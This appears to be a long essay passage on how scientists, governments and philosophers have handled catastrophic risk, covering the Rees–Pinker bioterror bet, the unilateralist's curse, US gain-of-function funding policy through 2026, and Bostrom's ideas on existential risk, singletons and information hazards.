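In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the two threats that could cause extinction this century. It measured threats mainly by how many years of healthy life might be lost to them. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports an estimate of 10.4 billion years for malicious AI, about the same as for obesity or natural pandemics. Doctors can already count the harm from obesity, but the figure for AI is theoretical, and the forecasters the commission consulted disagreed widely. The commission's total cannot be compared with Rees's 50 per cent, because it measures how much health people might lose, while he was estimating how likely one kind of disaster was.

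Events since 2003 have not tested Rees's estimate much either. At a constant risk of 0.71 per cent a year, civilisation had about an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without such a setback. Someone who first thought Rees's 50 per cent and a figure of 5 per cent equally plausible should now give Rees's figure a probability of about 46 per cent. The constant rate is also a simplification. Rees expected technology to make individuals more powerful over time, so he would probably have placed more of the risk later in the century.

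### Pinker's objections

Many reviewers admired the book. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, found it lucid, calm and well informed. The British diplomat and environmentalist Crispin Tickell doubted the odds, writing in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* that he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognised a problem. That hope is reasonable for problems that develop slowly, such as damage to the ozone layer, but an engineered epidemic might kill a great many people before anyone recognised it.

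Pinker made the more detailed case against Rees. He had written two books about long declines in violence, poverty and disease. He thought people misjudge the future because the news shows them each day's worst events. He added that people treat pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive, which rewards gloomy predictions. In his article with Rees, he wrote that doomsday predictions had all proved false and that unprecedented extreme events are unlikely.

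A prediction that everyone will die can only look false, because nobody would survive to see it come true. But Rees also predicted smaller disasters, and past events are evidence about those. A cult that spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984 made 751 people ill and killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans.

Pinker's best argument was that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a germ. If one person in ten million wants to kill indiscriminately, a world of eight billion has 800 such people. If one in a thousand of them is capable of it, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.8. But if better tools raise the capable share to one in ten, the number becomes 80. Pinker was right to multiply these factors, but technology could greatly change one of them, as Rees argued. Bostrom later included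 the few people willing to cause such destruction in his own argument, calling them the "apocalyptic residual".

Pinker also observed that a lone evil genius rarely achieves a great technical feat, and that complicated plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees replied that one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide. He compared the long improvement in human welfare to an investment that grows for years and then loses everything at once. Pinker accepted that wars and pandemics far worse than usual happen more often than people expect, so they disagreed mainly about how likely a deliberate or accidental release was.

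### The bet

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He expected that by then thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, including "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses. He hoped to lose the bet. Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, for a stake of $400 that would go to charity.

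Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, counts about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the terms excluded natural pandemics, so Rees had won only if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known cases appeared, and Pinker had won if it passed naturally from animals to people.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, but both men thought the evidence too weak and agreed to wait. In 2022 they adopted a rule from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two public health agencies, from a list of 11, said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. None of this was in the original terms. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) admitted that they had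 written the bet too vaguely to settle, because neither had expected the cause of a disaster to be so unclear.

The Metaculus question *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020) resolved to "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. The rule was a poor test of where the virus came from, because an agency that took no position counted in Pinker's favour. Most of the agencies had taken none, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Ridley, who thinks the virus leaked, had predicted that Rees would lose the bet because of bureaucratic inertia. Pinker expected to win, although he told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 0.6.

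The evidence is still disputed. On 25 January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency said a leak was more likely, but with "low confidence" and without new intelligence, according to ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). The statement came too late for the bet, and the CIA is not a health agency. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that a later poll of superforecasters favoured a natural origin by about as much as two years earlier.

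Proof that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory would support Rees's fear of error more than his fear of terror. It would show that professional scientists in a government laboratory could start a pandemic by accident, but not that a lone amateur could. No deliberate attack on the scale of the bet had happened by the end of 2020, which favours Pinker on that point. Both men agreed in 2021 that there was a case for better security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal germs. That case does not depend on how Covid-19 began, since a leak from a British laboratory caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007.

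### Rees after the book

In 2006, as president of the Royal Society, Rees praised the moratorium on recombinant DNA but thought a voluntary halt would by then be harder to arrange (*Martin Rees*, Physics Today, 2006). He and Pinker later attributed this to biologists working in more countries and under more commercial pressure than in 1975. In 2012 Rees helped to found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks, which partly answered Turney's complaint about the lack of solutions.

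Rees held to his view of the stakes. In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), he called this "a critical century", the first in which one species could determine the planet's future. His 2022 book, *If Science Is to Save Us*, gave more prominence to science as a remedy. According to the Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022), he thinks science might save people from climate change or an asteroid, but might also end human life through unregulated artificial intelligence or a weapon made in a laboratory.

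By December 2024 Rees thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin for Covid-19. But he told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China. He may be right about the diplomacy, but proof that a laboratory accident had killed millions would also give governments their strongest reason yet to accept the monitoring he wants.

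## From scientists' conscience to state control, 2001–2026

Until about 2001, scientists who feared their own research mostly tried to restrain one another, as the biologists did at Asilomar. Since then, people who fear research on pathogens, including Rees, have increasingly asked governments to step in, partly because voluntary restraint can fail even if every scientist means well.

### One optimist is enough

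Suppose that several laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each wants what is best for everyone, and most decide to keep quiet. But if just one misjudges the danger and publishes, the others have kept quiet for nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. If each of n groups independently has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

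1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to 40 per cent for ten groups and 99.4 per cent for a hundred.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the risk from ordinary error. In their model, each group's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative. A group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical error) below zero, each group has about a 16 per cent chance of going ahead. With only four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. The average of their estimates may be accurate, but the project still goes ahead if the highest is above zero. Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) that auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder may have paid too much.

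One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, and it took only one who thought it harmless. Another is Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible, kept quiet at first, and told colleagues after war broke out. They give him too much credit by saying he set off the British bomb project, since Frisch and Peierls worked out separately that a bomb was feasible. But their separate work supports the paper's argument, because Rotblat's silence could not have stopped them.

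The 5 per cent calculation depends heavily on the groups being independent, but real laboratories read the same journals and consult the same experts. Suppose that nine dangerous projects in ten look so bad that nobody attempts them, while the tenth looks good enough that each group has an even chance of going ahead. Each group still goes ahead 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of a hundred does is only about 10 per cent. The drawback is that groups that make the same mistakes cannot correct one another.

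Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone. Talking to the others may help, unless the information itself is dangerous. A group that cannot talk to the others can ask what it should believe if it were the most optimistic of them. In one version of their model, a single group should go ahead if the evidence looks at all favourable, but each of four groups should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. A group can also "comply in action, defy in thought", as they put it, by keeping its own opinion but obeying a majority vote or an existing law.

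A vote among those able to act leaves out others affected by the decision, as well as people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project unwise. If projects are instead left to national laws and those laws differ, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries, because the government most optimistic about a project is the one most likely to allow it.

The main objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and concede that their rule might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the rule on this concession. The case is persuasive for letting people publish unpopular opinions or expose official lies, since others can respond, but weak for letting a single laboratory risk a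 pandemic, which nobody can undo.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse. That is true only if everyone is that careful, because one person who isn't could still go ahead. The model also assumes that everyone has good intentions, and ambition or malice would increase the danger.

### Bethe asks scientists to stop

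In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Hans Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop work on new nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. He wrote that whether or not governments agreed to stop, individual scientists could still influence the outcome "by withholding their skills" (Bethe, in *Letter from Nobel Laureate*). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) endorsed his letter, the first time it had made such an appeal. FAS reported in *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) that Glenn Seaborg, Herbert York and other veterans of the early weapons programmes had added their names. It also reported that the Pugwash movement had considered a similar appeal but never issued one, although all but one of its council members at that year's conference endorsed Bethe's.

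Others wanted scientists to make a formal promise. Rotblat, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize that December, suggested that scientists take a voluntary oath like the one doctors take. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction* asked scientists and engineers to promise never to work on such weapons. The oath Joy proposed in 2000 would also have required them to report violations.

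Refusals can slow a weapons programme that needs thousands of specialists, but they do much less to slow one that needs only a few. The pledges also defined the forbidden work by its purpose, which was building weapons, so a virologist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to design a vaccine could sign any of them in good faith.

In a 1997 letter to President Clinton, printed by the Acronym Institute, Bethe wanted the president and the heads of the weapons laboratories, as well as individual scientists, to adopt the appeal. He said he would not fund computer experiments, or even creative thought, aimed at new categories of nuclear weapons. A government may end such work by refusing to fund it, whereas a scientist who refuses to do it can usually be replaced.

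### Two answers in 2004

The anthrax letters of 2001 made biologists and officials look again at research that terrorists might use. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended that scientists continue to govern themselves. The report identified seven types of "experiments of concern", such as making a germ more lethal or making vaccines useless against it. Under its proposals, these experiments would need approval from the committees that already reviewed recombinant DNA research at about 400 American institutions. Journals would decide for themselves what was too dangerous to print.

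Miller reported in *National Academy proposes scientists self-police* that the system was also meant to cover privately funded scientists, but that they would take part voluntarily. The committee had good reasons for this, since biologists understand the experiments best and it thought that regulating only Americans would have little effect when the knowledge and tools were available worldwide. But the unilateralist's curse applies to reviewers too. If 400 committees independently considered the same unwise experiment, each with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that at least one approved it.

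In the same year, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* for giving outsiders more say. He held that people could not leave the prevention of disasters either to scientists or to politicians who knew no science. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the book covers dangers including asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change and pandemics started by terrorists. Peter (2005), in a review also titled *Catastrophe* on his investment blog, was persuaded that people do too little about disasters that are improbable but enormous.

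Posner also asked whether the danger of bioterrorism justified limits on civil liberties. He approached this as a question of costs and benefits, so a liberty could give way if the limit prevented enough harm. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a surveillance measure affects 300 million people, each of whom would pay $10 a year to avoid it. Its cost is $3 billion a year. Suppose also that an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people, and that officials value each life at $5 million, which makes the loss $50 trillion. The measure is then worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of the epidemic by

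$3 billion / $50 trillion = 0.006 percentage points

If people would pay $1,000 each to keep their privacy, the policy has to lower the chance by 0.6 percentage points, a hundred times as much. Nobody can measure a policy's effect on such rare events, so the answer depends largely on what the person doing the calculation already believes.

Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) accused Posner of frightening readers into accepting a bigger and more powerful government. The New York Review of Books pointed out that in his 2006 sequel about terrorism, he approved nearly all of the Bush administration's emergency measures, including coercive interrogation and wiretapping without warrants. A review on TeachPrivacy complained that when he weighed liberty against safety, the result always seemed to go against rights, and that civil libertarians weighed them too but judged the danger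 to be smaller. This is a fair criticism of how Posner used his method. But people who refuse to compare liberties with lives still have to decide which measures to accept, and they give others less chance to check their reasoning. Bostrom later made the same comparison when he considered worldwide surveillance.

### Bird flu and the first pauses

The US government set up an advisory board on biosecurity in 2004. Its hardest case came in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals. That December the board advised both journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details, though it had no power to compel them.

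In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. Meanwhile, a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. Both papers appeared that spring and summer.

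The researchers kept their promise, as the biologists had in 1974, but they had already done the experiments that caused the dispute. Much of the argument was therefore about keeping the details secret, which was hard once editors, reviewers and officials in several countries had seen them. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review certain research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins before another such dispute could arise.

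Accidents at government laboratories led to the next pause. In June 2014 dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and in July someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building in Maryland. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous, until officials had written rules for it. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The White House could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

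The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the funding pause in December 2017. Under the new rules, a panel at the health department would review proposed experiments likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic germ before they received funding. The panel later cleared work at Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, but the department did not name the reviewers. Government officials had taken over a decision that scientists used to make among themselves, and they made it less openly.

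### From review to prohibition

Universities had prepared for a broader set of review rules due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace them, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight, told agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. In June the NIH gave institutions twelve days to search their projects for this kind of research (Elliott, 2025).

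*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which took 441 days and is dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could significantly harm society and aims at, achieves or seriously risks one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it to spread and bringing back an extinct one. When scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, Kurzweil and Joy could only object. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the policy as ruling out any rebuilding of that virus, along with work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He supports the ban and notes that most of the seven categories come from the National Research Council's report, which he calls neglected.

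If a project might produce one of these outcomes, a single national review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their work is dangerous. If a project becomes dangerous, they must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise the danger can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. The policy also forbids federal funding for life sciences research in countries that the government considers a security concern.

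In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans only federal spending, however, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law. A privately funded laboratory can continue the work, although its institution may find it harder to get federal money later. Agencies had until mid-November to tell institutions how to comply, and the 2025 suspension remained in force until the new system was working.

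The NIH is also replacing the rules that followed Asilomar. In August 2026, it proposed extending its recombinant DNA guidelines to all biological hazards while removing paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026). The government thus still prefers precautions that depend on the risk for most experiments, and is trying prohibition only for the few it considers worst.

### The case against state control

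The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer buildings and better training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other specialists also warned of weaker preparation for epidemics. The policy's defenders can reply that it permits work on essential medicines and vaccines, and that safer buildings prevent leaks but not the misuse of published results.

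Uncertainty about what the ban covers may prevent more useful research than the ban itself does. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). For example, the rules list altering which species a germ infects, but scientists routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs. Most of that work should be allowed because it could not do much harm to society. But a scientist who guesses wrong risks five years without funding, and may prefer to study something else. Older rules used lists of named germs, which were easier to follow but missed anything nobody had thought to add. Clear examples of permitted work would help preserve useful research without weakening the ban.

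Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well officials are deciding. The new review body must name its members and report every year on its recommendations, an improvement on the anonymous panel of 2017. But its reports must leave out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security or business secrets. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a full explanation of why an experiment is dangerous could help someone repeat it.

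Regulators can also be captured, meaning that the people they regulate come to control them. Agencies that fund research want it to succeed, and under the new policy they still make the final decision, since the review body only makes recommendations. The White House's complaint in 2025 was largely that the government itself had approved risky research. Scientists reviewing their colleagues have a similar conflict of interest, so the risk of capture is a better argument for reviewers who don't depend on the funding agency than for a return to self-governance. The policy bars reviewers with conflicts of interest and allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless.

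The most serious objection to state control is that a government that takes over dangerous research may only be keeping it for itself. The history of germ weapons supports this objection. Biopreparat was a state programme, and the CIA kept toxins after a president had ordered their destruction. No private group has done anything comparable. The American policy covers federal agencies' own research, but it gives projects critical to national security a faster review, and no foreign inspector can check the results. Still, scientists' self-governance did not stop Biopreparat either, and most biologists there worked for the state. Outside inspection would answer the objection better than self-governance, but governments have refused it since 2001.

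One country's ban also doesn't bind the others. If each of ten countries has an independent 5 per cent chance of allowing a disastrous experiment, and one of them reliably forbids it, the chance that at least one country allows it falls only from 40 to 37 per cent. An American ban probably lowers the risk more than that, because the NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research and pays for work abroad. But it doesn't restrict laboratories funded by other governments or by companies.

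Officials can reach some of those laboratories through their suppliers. Few laboratories make all their own DNA, so companies that sell it can check orders, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to control uranium at the mine. The 2025 order also called for new screening rules. From 13 October 2026, American screeners were supposed to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Screening by function should catch more than a list can, but it is much harder to do. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the promised guidance.

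## Bostrom's path from existential risk to the urn, 2002–2017

Bostrom had been writing about dangerous technologies for about fifteen years when he and his colleagues named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. In April 2001, a year after Joy's essay, he gave a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He expanded it into a paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), which shaped much of the later debate.

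### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. Genocide is local but "terminal", meaning its victims die or never recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it threatens extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He judged risks by what people knew at the time, so igniting the atmosphere counted as an existential risk in 1945, although it later turned out to be physically impossible.

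Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names suggested by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is sudden extinction, as when someone deliberately releases replicators that eat the biosphere. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop much further, perhaps because a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and permanently stops progress. In a shriek, a few get the future they want and everyone else loses out. His example is a human mind, copied into a computer, that makes itself vastly more intelligent and imposes its own preferences on the world.

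A whimper is a slow loss of everything people value. Suppose that one group reinvests all its wealth and grows by 3 per cent a year, while another spends some of its wealth on art and play and grows by 2 per cent. If they start out equal, then after 500 years the first group will be richer by a factor of

(1.03/1.02)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 131

Nobody has attacked the second group, but it now owns less than 1 per cent of the total. If property rights are insecure, it may disappear.

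This classification depends on what one hopes for humanity. Bostrom took humanity's potential to be largely the chance to become "posthuman", with far greater abilities and much longer lives. McKibben, who thought enhancement would rob life of its meaning, would hardly call it a disaster if people stayed as they are. Bostrom put the probability of an existential disaster at 25 per cent at least, with no time limit, but that figure covers all four classes and not just extinction.

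*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that historical violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an endurable disaster can still be extremely horrible, but the complaint is fair about his description of the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

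### Why he did not propose a ban

Bostrom thanked Joy in the acknowledgements and mentioned the *Wired* essay only in a note, as having drawn attention to the subject. He gave two reasons to doubt relinquishment, though he did not use that term.

One reason was that people break bans. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while there were many independent powers and little surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because minor violations do little harm. With replicators that can live in the wild, a single violation could end humanity. His other reason was that a civilisation without advanced technology would already have suffered a crunch.

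Bostrom went further than Joy by supporting preemptive force. He considered a case in which one laboratory has built an assembler, others will soon follow, and dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them. He wanted countries to restrict the uses of assemblers, and monitor them thoroughly, until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and could not be persuaded, he thought the others should use force against it, even if it had attacked nobody. He argued that they could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might kill everyone.

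The argument is sound if the facts are as he supposed, but governments would have to act on estimates. In 2003, a year after the paper came out, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because if several countries can strike first, the most frightened one is likely to do so.

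For such choices, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Unlike Jonas's rule, it clearly favours a slightly risky device that removes a larger natural danger, but using it requires estimating the probabilities.

### The order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that people could prevent dangerous technologies, so he wanted them to influence when technologies were developed. This was his first statement of differential technological development. In biology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying new germ weapons for as long as possible.

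The principle is compatible with Bostrom's belief that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes him comparing technological progress to a traveller whose location after one hour may be hard to predict, although everyone can predict that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom thought that if history started again, the industrial revolution might happen at another time or place, but after a hundred thousand years people would probably have made all the same inventions. People can still do much to affect what happens before then, including whether their civilisation survives that long.

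Suppose that, at the present pace, someone will develop a weapon in year 20 and someone else a complete defence against it in year 30. Each year that the weapon exists without the defence carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 20 | Year 30 | 9.6% |
| All research at half speed | Year 40 | Year 60 | 18.2% |
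| All research at double speed | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Weapon delayed and defence hastened by 3 years each | Year 23 | Year 27 | 3.9% |
| Weapon delayed and defence hastened by 6 years each | Year 26 | Year 24 | None |

Both inventions arrive in every row, so the belief that everything will be invented does not affect the result. Slowing all research makes matters worse here because it lengthens the gap between the two inventions. That would change if governments used the extra years to agree on controls that lowered the yearly risk.

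In practice, people also have to know which inventions protect them. Bostrom recognised that many developments help attack and defence equally. He regarded these as neutral, but as an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" made them. Every government thinks itself responsible, so rivals could all follow this advice and end up in an arms race.

His view of the best order also changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it would speed up research and so shorten the dangerous gap, as in the third row of the table. He admitted that superintelligence had its own dangers but thought people would have to face them eventually. This is a weak reason for hurrying, since by his own principle people should first develop ways to control such a machine.

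He later gave much more attention to controlling such machines and came to worry about them more than any other technology, although his 2002 advice, if followed, would have hastened their development. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom set out to write a general book on existential risks, with chapters on biology and nanotechnology, but the chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014).

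### A single decision-maker

Some dangers remain even if everyone knows the best order of inventions, because no country wants to slow down alone. In his 2002 appendix, Bostrom suggested that a whimper might be avoidable only if there were a "singleton", his term for one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. Otherwise, if one society taxed the ruthless reinvestors to protect art and play, societies without the tax would overtake it.

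*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defined a singleton more fully as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code might be enough, if its followers everywhere favoured one another and punished those who broke it. People inside a singleton could still live in very different ways, as they do in a liberal state.

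A singleton could stop an arms race because it would have no rivals. The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority would have given one agency control of uranium, but the countries that had to trust that agency would have kept their armies and vetoes. A singleton would not depend on those countries' continued consent.

The same power would make its mistakes much harder to correct. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. Bostrom pointed out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these remedies. With good enough surveillance or mind-control technology, it might also prevent any challenge from within and last indefinitely. In his 2002 paper, he had recommended developing surveillance because it would make regulation easier to enforce, though he preferred a kind that also let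 citizens watch the authorities.

Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. He cited the long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is weak evidence, because large units also break up. The United Nations grew from 51 members at its founding to 191 when his note appeared, largely because empires had dissolved. He also noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, so a catastrophe might create support for stronger institutions, though that would be little help against a danger that leaves no survivors.

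### Dangerous truths

A singleton would also have to decide what people may know. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice reported producing a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice they infected and half the vaccinated ones. Bostrom's 2002 paper noted that the result had quickly appeared in an open journal and that scientists suspected a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. He could not see how anyone would contain such findings.

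Bostrom named the problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which he had circulated as a draft in 2009. An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. An accurate recipe for a plague is dangerous because it works, so people cannot counter it with a correction as they could a false claim.

*Types of information hazards* lists his definitions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public.

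Each type calls for a different kind of restraint. Kurzweil and Joy treated the 1918 influenza genome as a data hazard when they asked scientists to withhold the full sequence. Withholding details would not help with an idea hazard, since a short summary may give the idea away. Meselson was worried about an attention hazard when he chose to say little in public about germ weapons. Joy did not make these distinctions when he proposed limiting knowledge, and his own essay was arguably an attention hazard too.

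When Khatchadourian asked to watch a discussion at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre Bostrom had founded at Oxford, Bostrom hesitated and hinted at information hazards, but eventually agreed. Silence also has drawbacks, because people who have never heard of a danger cannot prepare for it.

### When stopping is the disaster

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the four classes. The crunch became "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of technology. He also argued that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous value.

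Khatchadourian reports one of his calculations. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a vast future full of digital minds, then lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. If N is the number of lives in that future, this means that

N × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁰

so N must be about 10⁴². Nobody can measure such a tiny change in risk, or tell whether a given policy raises or lowers it by that amount. The calculation also counts against a general halt to technology, because a small chance that the halt becomes permanent is a small chance of losing almost all those lives.

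Suppose that a worldwide halt would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but that the institutions enforcing it have an 8 per cent chance of never letting research resume. The chance of one disaster or the other is then

1 − 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 11.7 per cent

which is worse than no halt at all. If the chance of getting stuck were only 3 per cent, the total would be 6.9 per cent and the halt would be worthwhile. For someone who accepts Bostrom's values, then, a great deal depends on whether people could end a halt once they had begun it.

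Many people will not accept that permanent stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction, since billions of people living much as they do now, for as long as the Earth allows, would be far better than everybody dying. Bostrom groups them together only because he gives so much weight to what humanity might become. In 2015 he told AI researchers at the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity.

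A temporary halt sacrifices very little time by this reckoning. The Earth should remain habitable for about half a billion years, and a century is one five-millionth of that. But about 150,000 people died every day when Bostrom wrote his 2002 paper, and most people now alive would not live to see the end of a long moratorium. He acknowledged in the paper that if a desirable future has to include them, even an eighty-year delay might be an existential disaster, but he left the question open. More had raised the same objection to relinquishment. Large numbers of future people outweigh it only for those who think that possible people count as much as living ones.

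### From outcomes to conditions

The idea behind Bostrom's urn grew partly out of the question of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, even though there are billions of planets like the Earth, many of them much older. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. It may be the origin of life, in which case humanity is already past it, or it may still lie ahead.

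Bostrom doubted that natural disasters could be a filter of this kind, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Khatchadourian quotes his alternative, a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always destroys them. Life may be very rare, so the absence of signs of other civilisations does not show that such a technology exists. But the idea is already close to the black ball of his later work, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. The urn appears in the first heading of a working paper he put on his website in 2018, according to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a notice that lists the paper's contents.

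The words "by default" allow for a black ball that may destroy one society but spare another that has better policing or fewer people who want to use it. By contrast, a technology can explain why we see no other civilisations only if it destroys nearly all of them, however they are organised. The 2002 classes could not capture this difference, because they described how the future might be lost, not what would make a particular invention fatal. Badly programmed superintelligence, for instance, appeared among both the bangs and the shrieks.

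The 2002 paper already contained some of the missing conditions, scattered through its discussion of nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote that replicators were so dangerous because they needed no rare materials or large factories, because defences would be harder to build, and because somebody might want to release them. By 2018 he was classifying technologies by conditions like these, which concern the society that makes an invention as much as the invention.

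## The vulnerable world hypothesis, 2018–2019

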